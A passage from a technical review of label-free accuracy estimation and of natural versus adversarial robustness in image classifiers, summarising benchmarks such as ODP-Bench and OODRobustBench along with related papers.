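The average is 0.8. A second model with an average of 0.6 on the same images would rank lower. This model is right on two images out of three, so its score is not its accuracy. Converting scores into accuracies requires labelled examples of other shifts. If the model scored 0.9 on one labelled dataset with 85% accuracy and 0.7 on another with 61%, a straight line between these two points would predict 73% accuracy for a score of 0.8.

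The example also shows why the score is more useful for a whole dataset than for single images, since the least stable prediction is right and a more stable one is wrong.

### An independent comparison

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it compared each method's ranking of the models with their ranking by true accuracy. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table gives results for neighbourhood invariance, ATC, the agreement line and COTT. COTT compares the model's predicted labels on the new data with the mix of true labels in the validation data.

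| New data | Invariance | ATC | Agreement | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet-C, highest severity | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| RxRx1 | −0.54 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.51 | 0.30 | −0.64 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds | −0.19 | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.88 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | −0.79 | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.85 |

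Neighbourhood invariance is good but not outstanding on photographs. Its correlation was above 0.7 on 15 of the 27 image datasets, compared with 17 for ATC and 18 each for agreement and COTT. Of the ten methods, only neighbourhood invariance exceeded 0.7 on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. But its correlation was negative on four datasets, where choosing the model with the most stable predictions would tend to select a worse one.

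These are correlations across models, so a high value does not mean that a method can predict accuracy to within a few points. High correlations are also harder to achieve here than in many earlier studies, which compared only models of the same architecture.

### Testing predictions with an optimised change

Random transformations may miss a nearby decision boundary. Lee, Woo and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation of Deep Visual Models using Domain-Adaptive Adversarial Perturbation*, use an optimised change instead. Their method also needs a second model:

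1. Make a copy of the classifier and adapt it to the new data without labels.
2. For each new image x, search for the small change r that most alters the copy's output probabilities, with an L2 length of at most ε.
3. Compare the original classifier's label for x with the adapted copy's label for x + r. The share of images on which they differ is the estimated error.

The change compensates for errors that both models make. Suppose the original classifier mislabels 30 of 100 images and the adapted copy repeats 12 of those mistakes. If the models agree on all 70 images that the original classifies correctly, they differ on only 18, so the estimated error is 18%. If the optimised changes cause 12 more disagreements, the estimate rises to the correct 30%. The extra disagreements need not be on the 12 images that both models mislabelled, so the total can be right even if the method is wrong about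 many individual images.

A fixed ε sometimes gave large errors, so Lee and colleagues increase it for images where the adapted copy is uncertain or gives a different output from the original classifier. They also adjust it for the number of classes and the contrast of the new images.

The next table gives the average error of each method's accuracy predictions, in percentage points. Difference of confidences subtracts the drop in average confidence from the validation accuracy. Two-model disagreement uses the share of images on which two separately trained models differ as its estimate of the error rate. Representation matching trains additional adapted models and requires the original labelled data.

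| New data | Difference of confidences | Two-model disagreement | Representation matching | Optimised change, adaptive ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits from other sources | 14.62 | 27.80 | 11.33 | 2.15 |
| Office-31, office objects | 5.00 | 9.79 | 2.73 | 2.51 |
| Office-Home, art to photographs | 25.62 | 37.52 | 3.66 | 4.98 |
| VisDA, synthetic to real images | 15.72 | 29.31 | 4.41 | 1.73 |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10-C | 18.91 | 2.99 | 2.17 | 3.06 |
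| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-100-C | 48.64 | 6.33 | 1.90 | 3.28 |
| Average of all 63 settings | 27.37 | 14.00 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Overall, the optimised change predicts accuracy as well as representation matching, and its main advantage is that it does not need the original data. Much of its accuracy comes from the adapted copy. When Lee and colleagues applied the changes directly to the original classifier on the digit and Office-31 tests, the average error was about three points higher. The distance to the original classifier's boundary therefore predicts accuracy less well on its own.

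Lee and colleagues did not test ATC or the agreement line, and comparing errors across papers is unreliable. For two-model disagreement, Lee and colleagues measured an error of 2.99 points on CIFAR-10, while Garg and colleagues measured 6.55 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. This difference is larger than the gap between ATC and the optimised change on similar data.

### Newer methods

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every class, but networks trained on unbalanced data tend to be overconfident on common classes and underconfident on rare ones. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) improve confidence-based estimates by calibrating each class separately and combining several confidence scores. Across six tasks and 6,572 test settings, they report 43% lower estimation error than earlier methods on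 real-world classification and more than 50% lower on segmentation, which labels each pixel. Their method can also estimate how many cases of a rare disease a model misses, errors that overall accuracy can hide.

In *Learning to Evaluate*, Pham, Huynh and Yin (2026) train an evaluator on a pool of reference models so that it can assess a new model efficiently. They report stable and accurate estimates for different architectures and types of data.

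Comparing predicted labels with the original mix of labels, as COTT does, has also worked for radar. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most of a related method's errors stayed below 10 points and did not clearly grow as the predicted labels moved away from the original mix. This approach is risky if the true mix of labels changes, which may explain COTT's strongly negative correlation on CheXpert.

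### What stability adds to confidence

Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, explain why stability often repeats what confidence already shows. Let γ be the gap between the two highest logits, and let Δ be the list of changes that a transformation makes to the logits. The label can change only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

The predicted label changes only if another label's logit closes the whole gap to the top logit. A Δ of a given length narrows that gap most when it raises the other logit by as much as it lowers the top one. If the gap is 3 and Δ has length 2, the gap can shrink by at most 2√2 ≈ 2.83, so the label cannot change.

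The original output already contains γ, so stability can add information only through Δ. On clean data, among predictions with similar gaps, the length of Δ separated correct from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than guessing. Across 201 evaluations, a score combining label stability and changes in confidence was worse than confidence alone at detecting errors on clean data in every model family.

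Stability did add information on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, where confidence was misleading. These tests concern individual predictions, so averaging stability over a dataset could still help. The results suggest comparing any invariance score with a confidence-based estimate before spending compute on the extra predictions.

### When stable predictions are wrong

A model that relies on a misleading cue can make the same wrong prediction even when the image is slightly altered. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, most blond people in the training data are women, and models learn to label blond men as "not blond" with high confidence. A slight crop or rotation does not remove the cue, so the model keeps giving the wrong label. On this group, invariance had a correlation of only 0.03 with accuracy. *ODP-Bench* attributes much of the failure on such groups to misleading cues,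 because the methods it tested worked well on groups defined only by the type of object.

Kalita and Singh also found many stable errors on retinal scans. Correcting for a change in the mix of diseases between the training and test data removed about 40% of the gap between stability and accuracy but left the rest unexplained.

The choice of transformations determines what the score measures. A model trained on flipped images may be very stable under flips but fail in fog. Some transformations also change the correct label, as when a 6 turned upside down becomes a 9. In Kalita and Singh's tests, the benefit of stability under noise did not extend to other kinds of shift. Unsuitable transformations may also explain the negative correlations on microscope images, though *ODP-Bench* does not test this. It leaves out invariance for the two text datasets because sentences have no obvious equivalent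 of a small crop or rotation.

An attacker can make wrong labels stable. OptMargin, the attack that defeated Cao and Gong's vote, looks for images whose noisy copies are also misclassified, so a dataset of such images could have a high invariance score and almost no correct predictions. Ordinary PGD is easier to detect. At a budget of 2/255, Kalita and Singh's stability score separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 83%, compared with 37% for confidence. An attacker who also penalises instability can evade this check, but succeeds much less often.

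Labelling a small random sample of the new data avoids these problems because it measures correctness directly and requires no assumption about the shift. If the true accuracy is 80%, labelling 100 inputs gives an estimate that is off by about 3.2 points on average, close to the 3.33-point average error of Lee and colleagues' method.

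## Whether natural and adversarial robustness go together

Training a classifier to withstand attacks usually also makes it more robust to random noise, because both kinds of robustness depend largely on how far an image is from the decision boundary. The benefit shrinks or disappears as the shift becomes less like noise. Adversarially trained networks do worse than ordinary ones on foggy images, gain almost nothing on most newly collected photographs, and may rely more on misleading cues. Some of the networks that handle corruption best have almost no resistance to attack.

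### Random noise and worst-case changes

An attacker can move an image straight towards the boundary, whereas a random step from a CIFAR-10 image covers only about 1/55 of its length in that direction. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the cases in between. They let the attacker choose the best direction, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions out of the input's d dimensions. If the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r, the shortest label-changing step within the subspace has a length of about

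√(d/m) · r

For m = 1, the direction is random and the factor is √d, which is 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 390 for a standard ImageNet input. For m = d, the attack is unrestricted and the factor is 1. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one, and that change may still be too small to see.

The formula also holds approximately for boundaries that curve gently enough. Fawzi and colleagues checked it on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. In subspaces with 1% of the dimensions, the label-changing steps were on average 4% to 10% longer than the formula predicts. They did not measure smaller subspaces this way, so the evidence for the purely random case is mostly theoretical.

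Even a highly structured change to an image can alter the label a network gives it. Fawzi and colleagues made one entirely from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different positions and sizes. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple. Natural shifts are often structured too, but nobody chooses them to cross the decision boundary.

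### The nearest error and the error rate in noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, used a classifier's error rate in noise to predict how close its nearest error is. Suppose the errors around an image fill a half-space, the worst case in the proof for randomized smoothing. If the classifier mislabels a share μ of the image's copies with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the nearest error lies at a distance of

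r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse normal function. For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 0.23 away. For a CIFAR-10 image, with its 3,072 pixel values, the noise itself has a typical length of 5.5, about 24 times as much.

The error rate at this noise level would have to fall to about three in ten million for the nearest error to lie at an L2 distance of 0.5, the usual perturbation budget for CIFAR-10.

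Real networks roughly follow the formula. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images lay close to the predicted relationship. On CIFAR-10, training on noisy images and adversarial training both raised the tolerated noise level and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on noise tolerance and adversarial training had the larger effect on distance. The adversarially trained network departed most from the formula, and its nearest errors were farther away than predicted. Since PGD gives only an upper bound on that distance, the true departure may be smaller.

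For noisy images, a theorem proves part of this link for every classifier. If a classifier mislabels a share μ of an image's noisy copies, with μ below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. The theorem does not cover the clean image itself, so a classifier could be right everywhere close to it and still make many errors farther out.

One of Mądry and colleagues' networks, trained adversarially on MNIST, appears to turn each pixel black or white, which removes small changes, but strong noise pushes many pixels across the threshold. Ford and colleagues found that it classified 78.2% of digits correctly under noise of σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. This fits He and colleagues' finding that adversarial training moved the decision boundary closer to MNIST images in random directions.

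Measuring accuracy in noise is also a quick way to check a new defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that attackers had already broken, and found that none had improved accuracy in noise.

### Corruptions that adversarial training helps and harms

Ford and colleagues also tested three networks of the same type on CIFAR-10-C. The table shows accuracy averaged over the five severities.

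| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training on noise, σ up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3% | 82.8% | 91.8% |
| Glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| JPEG compression | 77.2% | 85.4% | 90.0% |
| Motion blur | 81.2% | 80.5% | 71.6% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| All corruptions | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

Adversarial training raised the overall average by 4.6 points, but its effect varied widely. It added more than 20 points on shot noise and glass blur, lost more than 15 on fog and contrast, and differed even among types of blur.

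Ford and colleagues do not explain the losses. One plausible reason is that fog and low contrast shrink the differences between neighbouring parts of an image, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences may ignore the object too. This would also explain why networks trained on noise, which learn to do the same, did even worse on contrast.

Robustness to noise can also be narrow. An ImageNet network trained on noisy images classified 57% of images correctly under the heaviest Gaussian noise. Accuracy fell to 10% when Ford and colleagues used the published versions of these images, which had gone through JPEG compression, although a person can hardly see the difference.

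### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues (2020), in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, proposed a measurement that reflects how quickly the classifier's confidence changes near the boundary. They take a training image x_r with predicted label i and attack it to obtain an image x_s with predicted label j. Let g(x) be the softmax probability of i minus that of j. The boundary's thickness is the average length of the part of the line between the two images where g lies between two fixed values, α and β:

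Θ = E[ ‖x_r − x_s‖ · ∫₀¹ 1{α < g(x(t)) < β} dt ]

Here x(t) = t·x_r + (1 − t)·x_s moves along the line, E is the average over pairs of images, and 1{…} equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. Yang and colleagues mostly used α = 0 and β = 0.75. With these values and two classes, the formula gives the distance from a tie to the point where label i has a probability of 87.5%.

For a linear classifier with two classes and weights w, this distance is 1.95/‖w‖. With w = (3, 4), it is 0.39. Doubling the weights and the bias leaves the boundary in place but halves the thickness to 0.19. Thickness can therefore change while the decision regions stay the same, so it measures something different from the distance to the boundary.

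In experiments by Yang and colleagues, networks with thicker boundaries had greater natural and adversarial robustness. The researchers trained several types of CIFAR-10 network in three ways: with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels; with standard training; and without the usual penalty on large weights. Mixup gave the thickest boundaries and the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and omitting the penalty gave the thinnest boundaries and the lowest accuracy. Among adversarially trained networks with different training settings, those with thicker boundaries were also more accurate under attack, while the average distance to the boundary did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

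These are correlations, so they do not show that thickness itself causes robustness. Yang and colleagues tested this more directly with noisy mixup, which they designed to thicken the boundary. It replaces one image in some of the blends with pure noise and gives that noise an extra label, "none".

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Corrupted | PGD, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 2.0% |
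| CIFAR-10 | Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 11.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 78.3% | 51.3% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | Noisy mixup | 72.2% | 52.5% | 1.5% |

A single change to training can thus improve both kinds of robustness. But the attack used only 20 steps, and 11.7% is far below what adversarial training achieves. On CIFAR-100, the gains were small and clean accuracy fell by six points.

### Effective robustness on new photographs

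A classifier may do well on shifted data simply because it is a better classifier in general. To separate this from robustness, Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − trend(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The trend gives the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy. They fit it to models without any special robustness training.

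Suppose ordinary models with 90% clean accuracy get 78% on the shifted data, and those with 80% get 68%. Adversarial training lowers one model's clean accuracy from 90% to 80% and its accuracy on the shifted data from 78% to 75%. Its effective robustness is now 75 − 68 = 7 points, its lead over ordinary models with the same clean accuracy. Its change in accuracy on the shifted data, which Taori and colleagues call relative robustness, is 75 − 78 = −3 points. A useful method should be positive on both measures.

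"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used some robustness method. On four sets of newly collected photographs and video frames, clean accuracy predicted shifted accuracy well, and robustness methods rarely raised a model above this trend. The paper then compared effective robustness (accuracy beyond what the trend predicts) on one of these sets, ImageNetV2, with effective robustness under PGD attacks. Excluding standard models, the correlation was −0.05. With corrupted images instead of attacks, it was 0.24.

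*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (2022) reports a similar split. Models that made more errors under attack also tended to make more errors on both artificially corrupted images and data from new sources, but clean accuracy fully explained the relationship for new sources.

Taori and colleagues found two exceptions in which adversarial training helped. One was a test on short stretches of video, where a model gets credit only if it correctly classifies every one of about 20 neighbouring frames. This test resembles an attack, since the score depends on the worst of many small changes. On two such datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points. However, the average relative robustness of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 models was −8.5 and −0.7 points, so ordinary models were still more accurate on these frames.

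The other exception was ImageNet-R, the collection of renditions. A model that combined PGD training with a component that removes noise from its internal features had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Adversarial training may have helped because renditions often lack the texture of real objects. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such training makes networks rely less on texture and more on shape.

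### Larger datasets and pretrained models

Taori and colleagues found that training on much more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts. It raised effective robustness by up to 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, but on ImageNetV2 the best large model only narrowed the accuracy drop from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Some models trained on hundreds of millions of images showed no gain.

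Model size alone seems to matter less. *CNS-Bench* (2025) found that larger versions of DeiT3, a vision transformer, were more accurate under shift, but that their higher clean accuracy explained the improvement. At equal clean accuracy, size and accuracy under shift had a correlation of −0.36.

A large pretrained model can be robust to natural distribution shift without being robust to adversarial attacks. CLIP is much more accurate on ImageNet-R than the networks in the DRQ experiments, but even very weak attacks cause it to misclassify images.

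### Attacks on shifted images

A deployed classifier may face distribution shift and an attack at once, as when an attacker alters a foggy photograph. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measured robust accuracy on shifted data for 706 models. The shifts came from 15 corruptions and eight other datasets, including ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-R. The attack it used was about 32 times as fast as AutoAttack and gave similar results.

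Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, 20 points for those trained against L2 attacks and 27 points for ImageNet models. Li and colleagues point out that the most robust models lose the most, which is true in percentage points but not necessarily as a share of their initial robust accuracy. The leading CIFAR-10 model fell from 70.7% to 44.4%, keeping 63% of its robust accuracy, while one of the weakest fell from 43.3% to 25.3%, keeping 58%.

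For most of these shifts, robust accuracy on the original data predicted robust accuracy on the shifted data, with a linear fit explaining over 90% of the variation between models. Clean accuracy had no evident correlation with robust accuracy on the shifted data for CIFAR-10, and only a weak one for ImageNet. According to the OODRobustBench website, the trend in robust accuracy doesn't follow from the known trend in clean accuracy, because robust and clean accuracy usually move in opposite directions.

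The linear fit was worse for noise, fog, contrast and ImageNet-A. One training method lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of nine. For fog on ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on the original images came with a gain of only about one point on foggy images.

Li and colleagues extended the lines to a hypothetical model with 100% robust accuracy on the original data. They predicted that its robust accuracy on shifted data would fall to 66% for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks, and to 43% for ImageNet. These predictions extrapolate far beyond any existing model, so they are better read as a description of the current trend than as a limit.

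The next table compares four CIFAR-10 models from the same study. PLAT and CARD-Deck are among the leading methods on RobustBench's list for corrupted images, and MSD+REx combines adversarial training against several attacks with a method designed for distribution shift. Shifted accuracy gives equal weight to corrupted images and other datasets.

| Training method | Clean | Attacked | Shifted | Shifted and attacked |
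|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 83.4% | 49.4% | 64.6% | 30.2% |
| PLAT | 94.7% | 0.1% | 80.3% | 0.0% |
| CARD-Deck | 96.5% | 1.0% | 83.5% | 0.5% |
| MSD+REx | 78.0% | 43.3% | 59.9% | 26.2% |

PLAT and CARD-Deck classify far more shifted images correctly than the adversarially trained model, but an attacker can make them fail on almost every image. This is consistent with the formula for noise, because even a 1% error rate on noisy copies is enough for an error to lie very close to almost every image. The combined method did worse than plain adversarial training in every column, although a better combination may be possible.

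### Rotation

There is less evidence on rotation. The closest result from Li and colleagues involves StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness. Among CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity attacks, accuracy under those attacks was almost uncorrelated with accuracy under StAdv. A network trained on StAdv images had only 0.1% accuracy under L-infinity attack.

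Random rotations are milder than StAdv because they are not optimised to cause errors. In Schwinn and colleagues' tests with ordinary prediction, the CIFAR-10 network trained on augmented images was far more accurate on rotated images than the three adversarially trained ones. The networks also differed in other ways, so the gap does not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Still, it suggests that someone mainly concerned about rotation should consider training on augmented images first.

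### Misleading correlations

Some shifts break a link between the label and a misleading cue, such as the link between hair colour and gender in CelebA. In Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, the cue is the background, which is usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds in the training data. With data like this, higher clean accuracy can come with lower accuracy after the shift, as the title of *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) indicates.

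Adversarial training can make this problem worse. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) report in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* that Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi showed in 2022 that training against L2 attacks increases reliance on misleading features. Training against L-infinity attacks did so when the misleading feature had a larger scale than the true one. An intuitive reason is that adversarial training makes fine details less useful. If the shape of a beak is a fine detail and the background is not, the background becomes relatively more useful for classification.

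Wang and colleagues examine when this happens, using a linear classifier and data with one true feature and one misleading feature. The misleading feature agrees with the label in a share ζ of the training data, but in only half of the test data. They train a classifier, perturb the training data to attack it, train a second classifier on the perturbed data and compare the two on unperturbed test data.

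The choice of norm determines which feature the attack weakens more. Suppose the class averages are at ±2 for the true feature and ±1 for the misleading one, and the first classifier weights the true feature four times as heavily as the misleading one. The table shows how each attack moves the average training example for which both features agree with the label. Both attacks move it the same total distance, 0.71.

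| Training data | True feature | Misleading feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.0 |
| L-infinity attack, ε = 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 3.0 |
| L2 attack, ε = 0.71 | 1.31 | 0.83 | 1.6 |

The L-infinity attack moves both features equally, so the weaker, misleading feature loses a larger share of its value. The L2 attack moves each feature in proportion to its weight, so it reduces the true feature more. A second classifier should therefore rely more on the true feature after the L-infinity attack and less after the L2 attack. If the misleading feature were the stronger one, the true feature would lose the larger share under the L-infinity attack.

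Wang and colleagues found similar results in their full analysis. L2 perturbations generally lowered accuracy on the balanced test data. L-infinity perturbations raised it over a broad range of feature strengths when the misleading correlation was moderate. When the correlation was very strong, they raised accuracy only if the true feature was easier to learn than the misleading one, and lowered it if the misleading feature was easier. Ordinary adversarial training, which creates new perturbations at every step, showed the same patterns.

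These results come from linear models and artificial data with two features. The perturbations were very small, with ε = 0.01 for class averages between 0.5 and 3, so the results are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. Nobody can easily measure how separable the true and misleading features are in real photographs, so it is hard to predict which case applies.

*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that adversarial training changes the cues that real networks use. It compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 unaltered ImageNet validation images. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.0% of the images, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.3%. After fine detail was removed from the images that only the adversarially trained network had classified correctly,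 the ordinary network got up to 31.8% of them right, which suggests that fine detail had caused those errors.

Part of this recovery may be a selection effect. The group contained only images that the ordinary network got wrong, so any change to the images could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but a similar number of new ones took their place. Adversarial training therefore avoids some errors on ordinary photographs, but which errors it avoids can depend on small changes to the images.

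### Why studies reach different answers

Ford and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness should improve together, while Taori and colleagues found almost no correlation between them. These results are compatible because the two groups studied different shifts. Ford and colleagues studied attacks, noise and other changes to existing images, which Taori and colleagues classify as synthetic shifts. Taori and colleagues found the near-zero correlation on new photographs, which may differ in their objects, angles and backgrounds. A larger distance to the decision boundary in pixel space offers little protection against such differences.

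Whether clean accuracy predicts accuracy under a given shift can also depend on which models are compared. Among ordinary CIFAR-10 models, clean accuracy barely predicts accuracy under Gaussian noise, with an R² near zero, but Li and colleagues found an R² of about 0.8 among adversarially trained models. They suggest that noise harms ordinary models to very different degrees, and that adversarial training reduces these differences. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) offers a theoretical reason why the linear trend can fail under noise. In a simple model of the data, the trend holds when the shift preserves the original pattern of variation between pixels, but equal, independent noise on every pixel changes that pattern.

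A correlation across models is also weaker evidence than the result of changing how models are trained. Taori and colleagues found that accuracy under blur or brightness changes was a relatively good predictor of accuracy on new photographs, but models trained on blurred or brightened images did not have substantial effective robustness on those photographs.

The comparison between models also depends on how severe the shift is. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another may disappear when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger, and that large pretrained models are brittle in this way too. In the tests by Ford and colleagues, the adversarially trained network trailed the ordinary one by 8 points at the mildest contrast change and by 30 at the most severe. The network trained on noise trailed the ordinary one by 4 points at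 the mildest level and by 66 at the most severe. A test at the mildest level alone would therefore have ranked the noise-trained network above the adversarially trained one, the reverse of their order at the most severe level.
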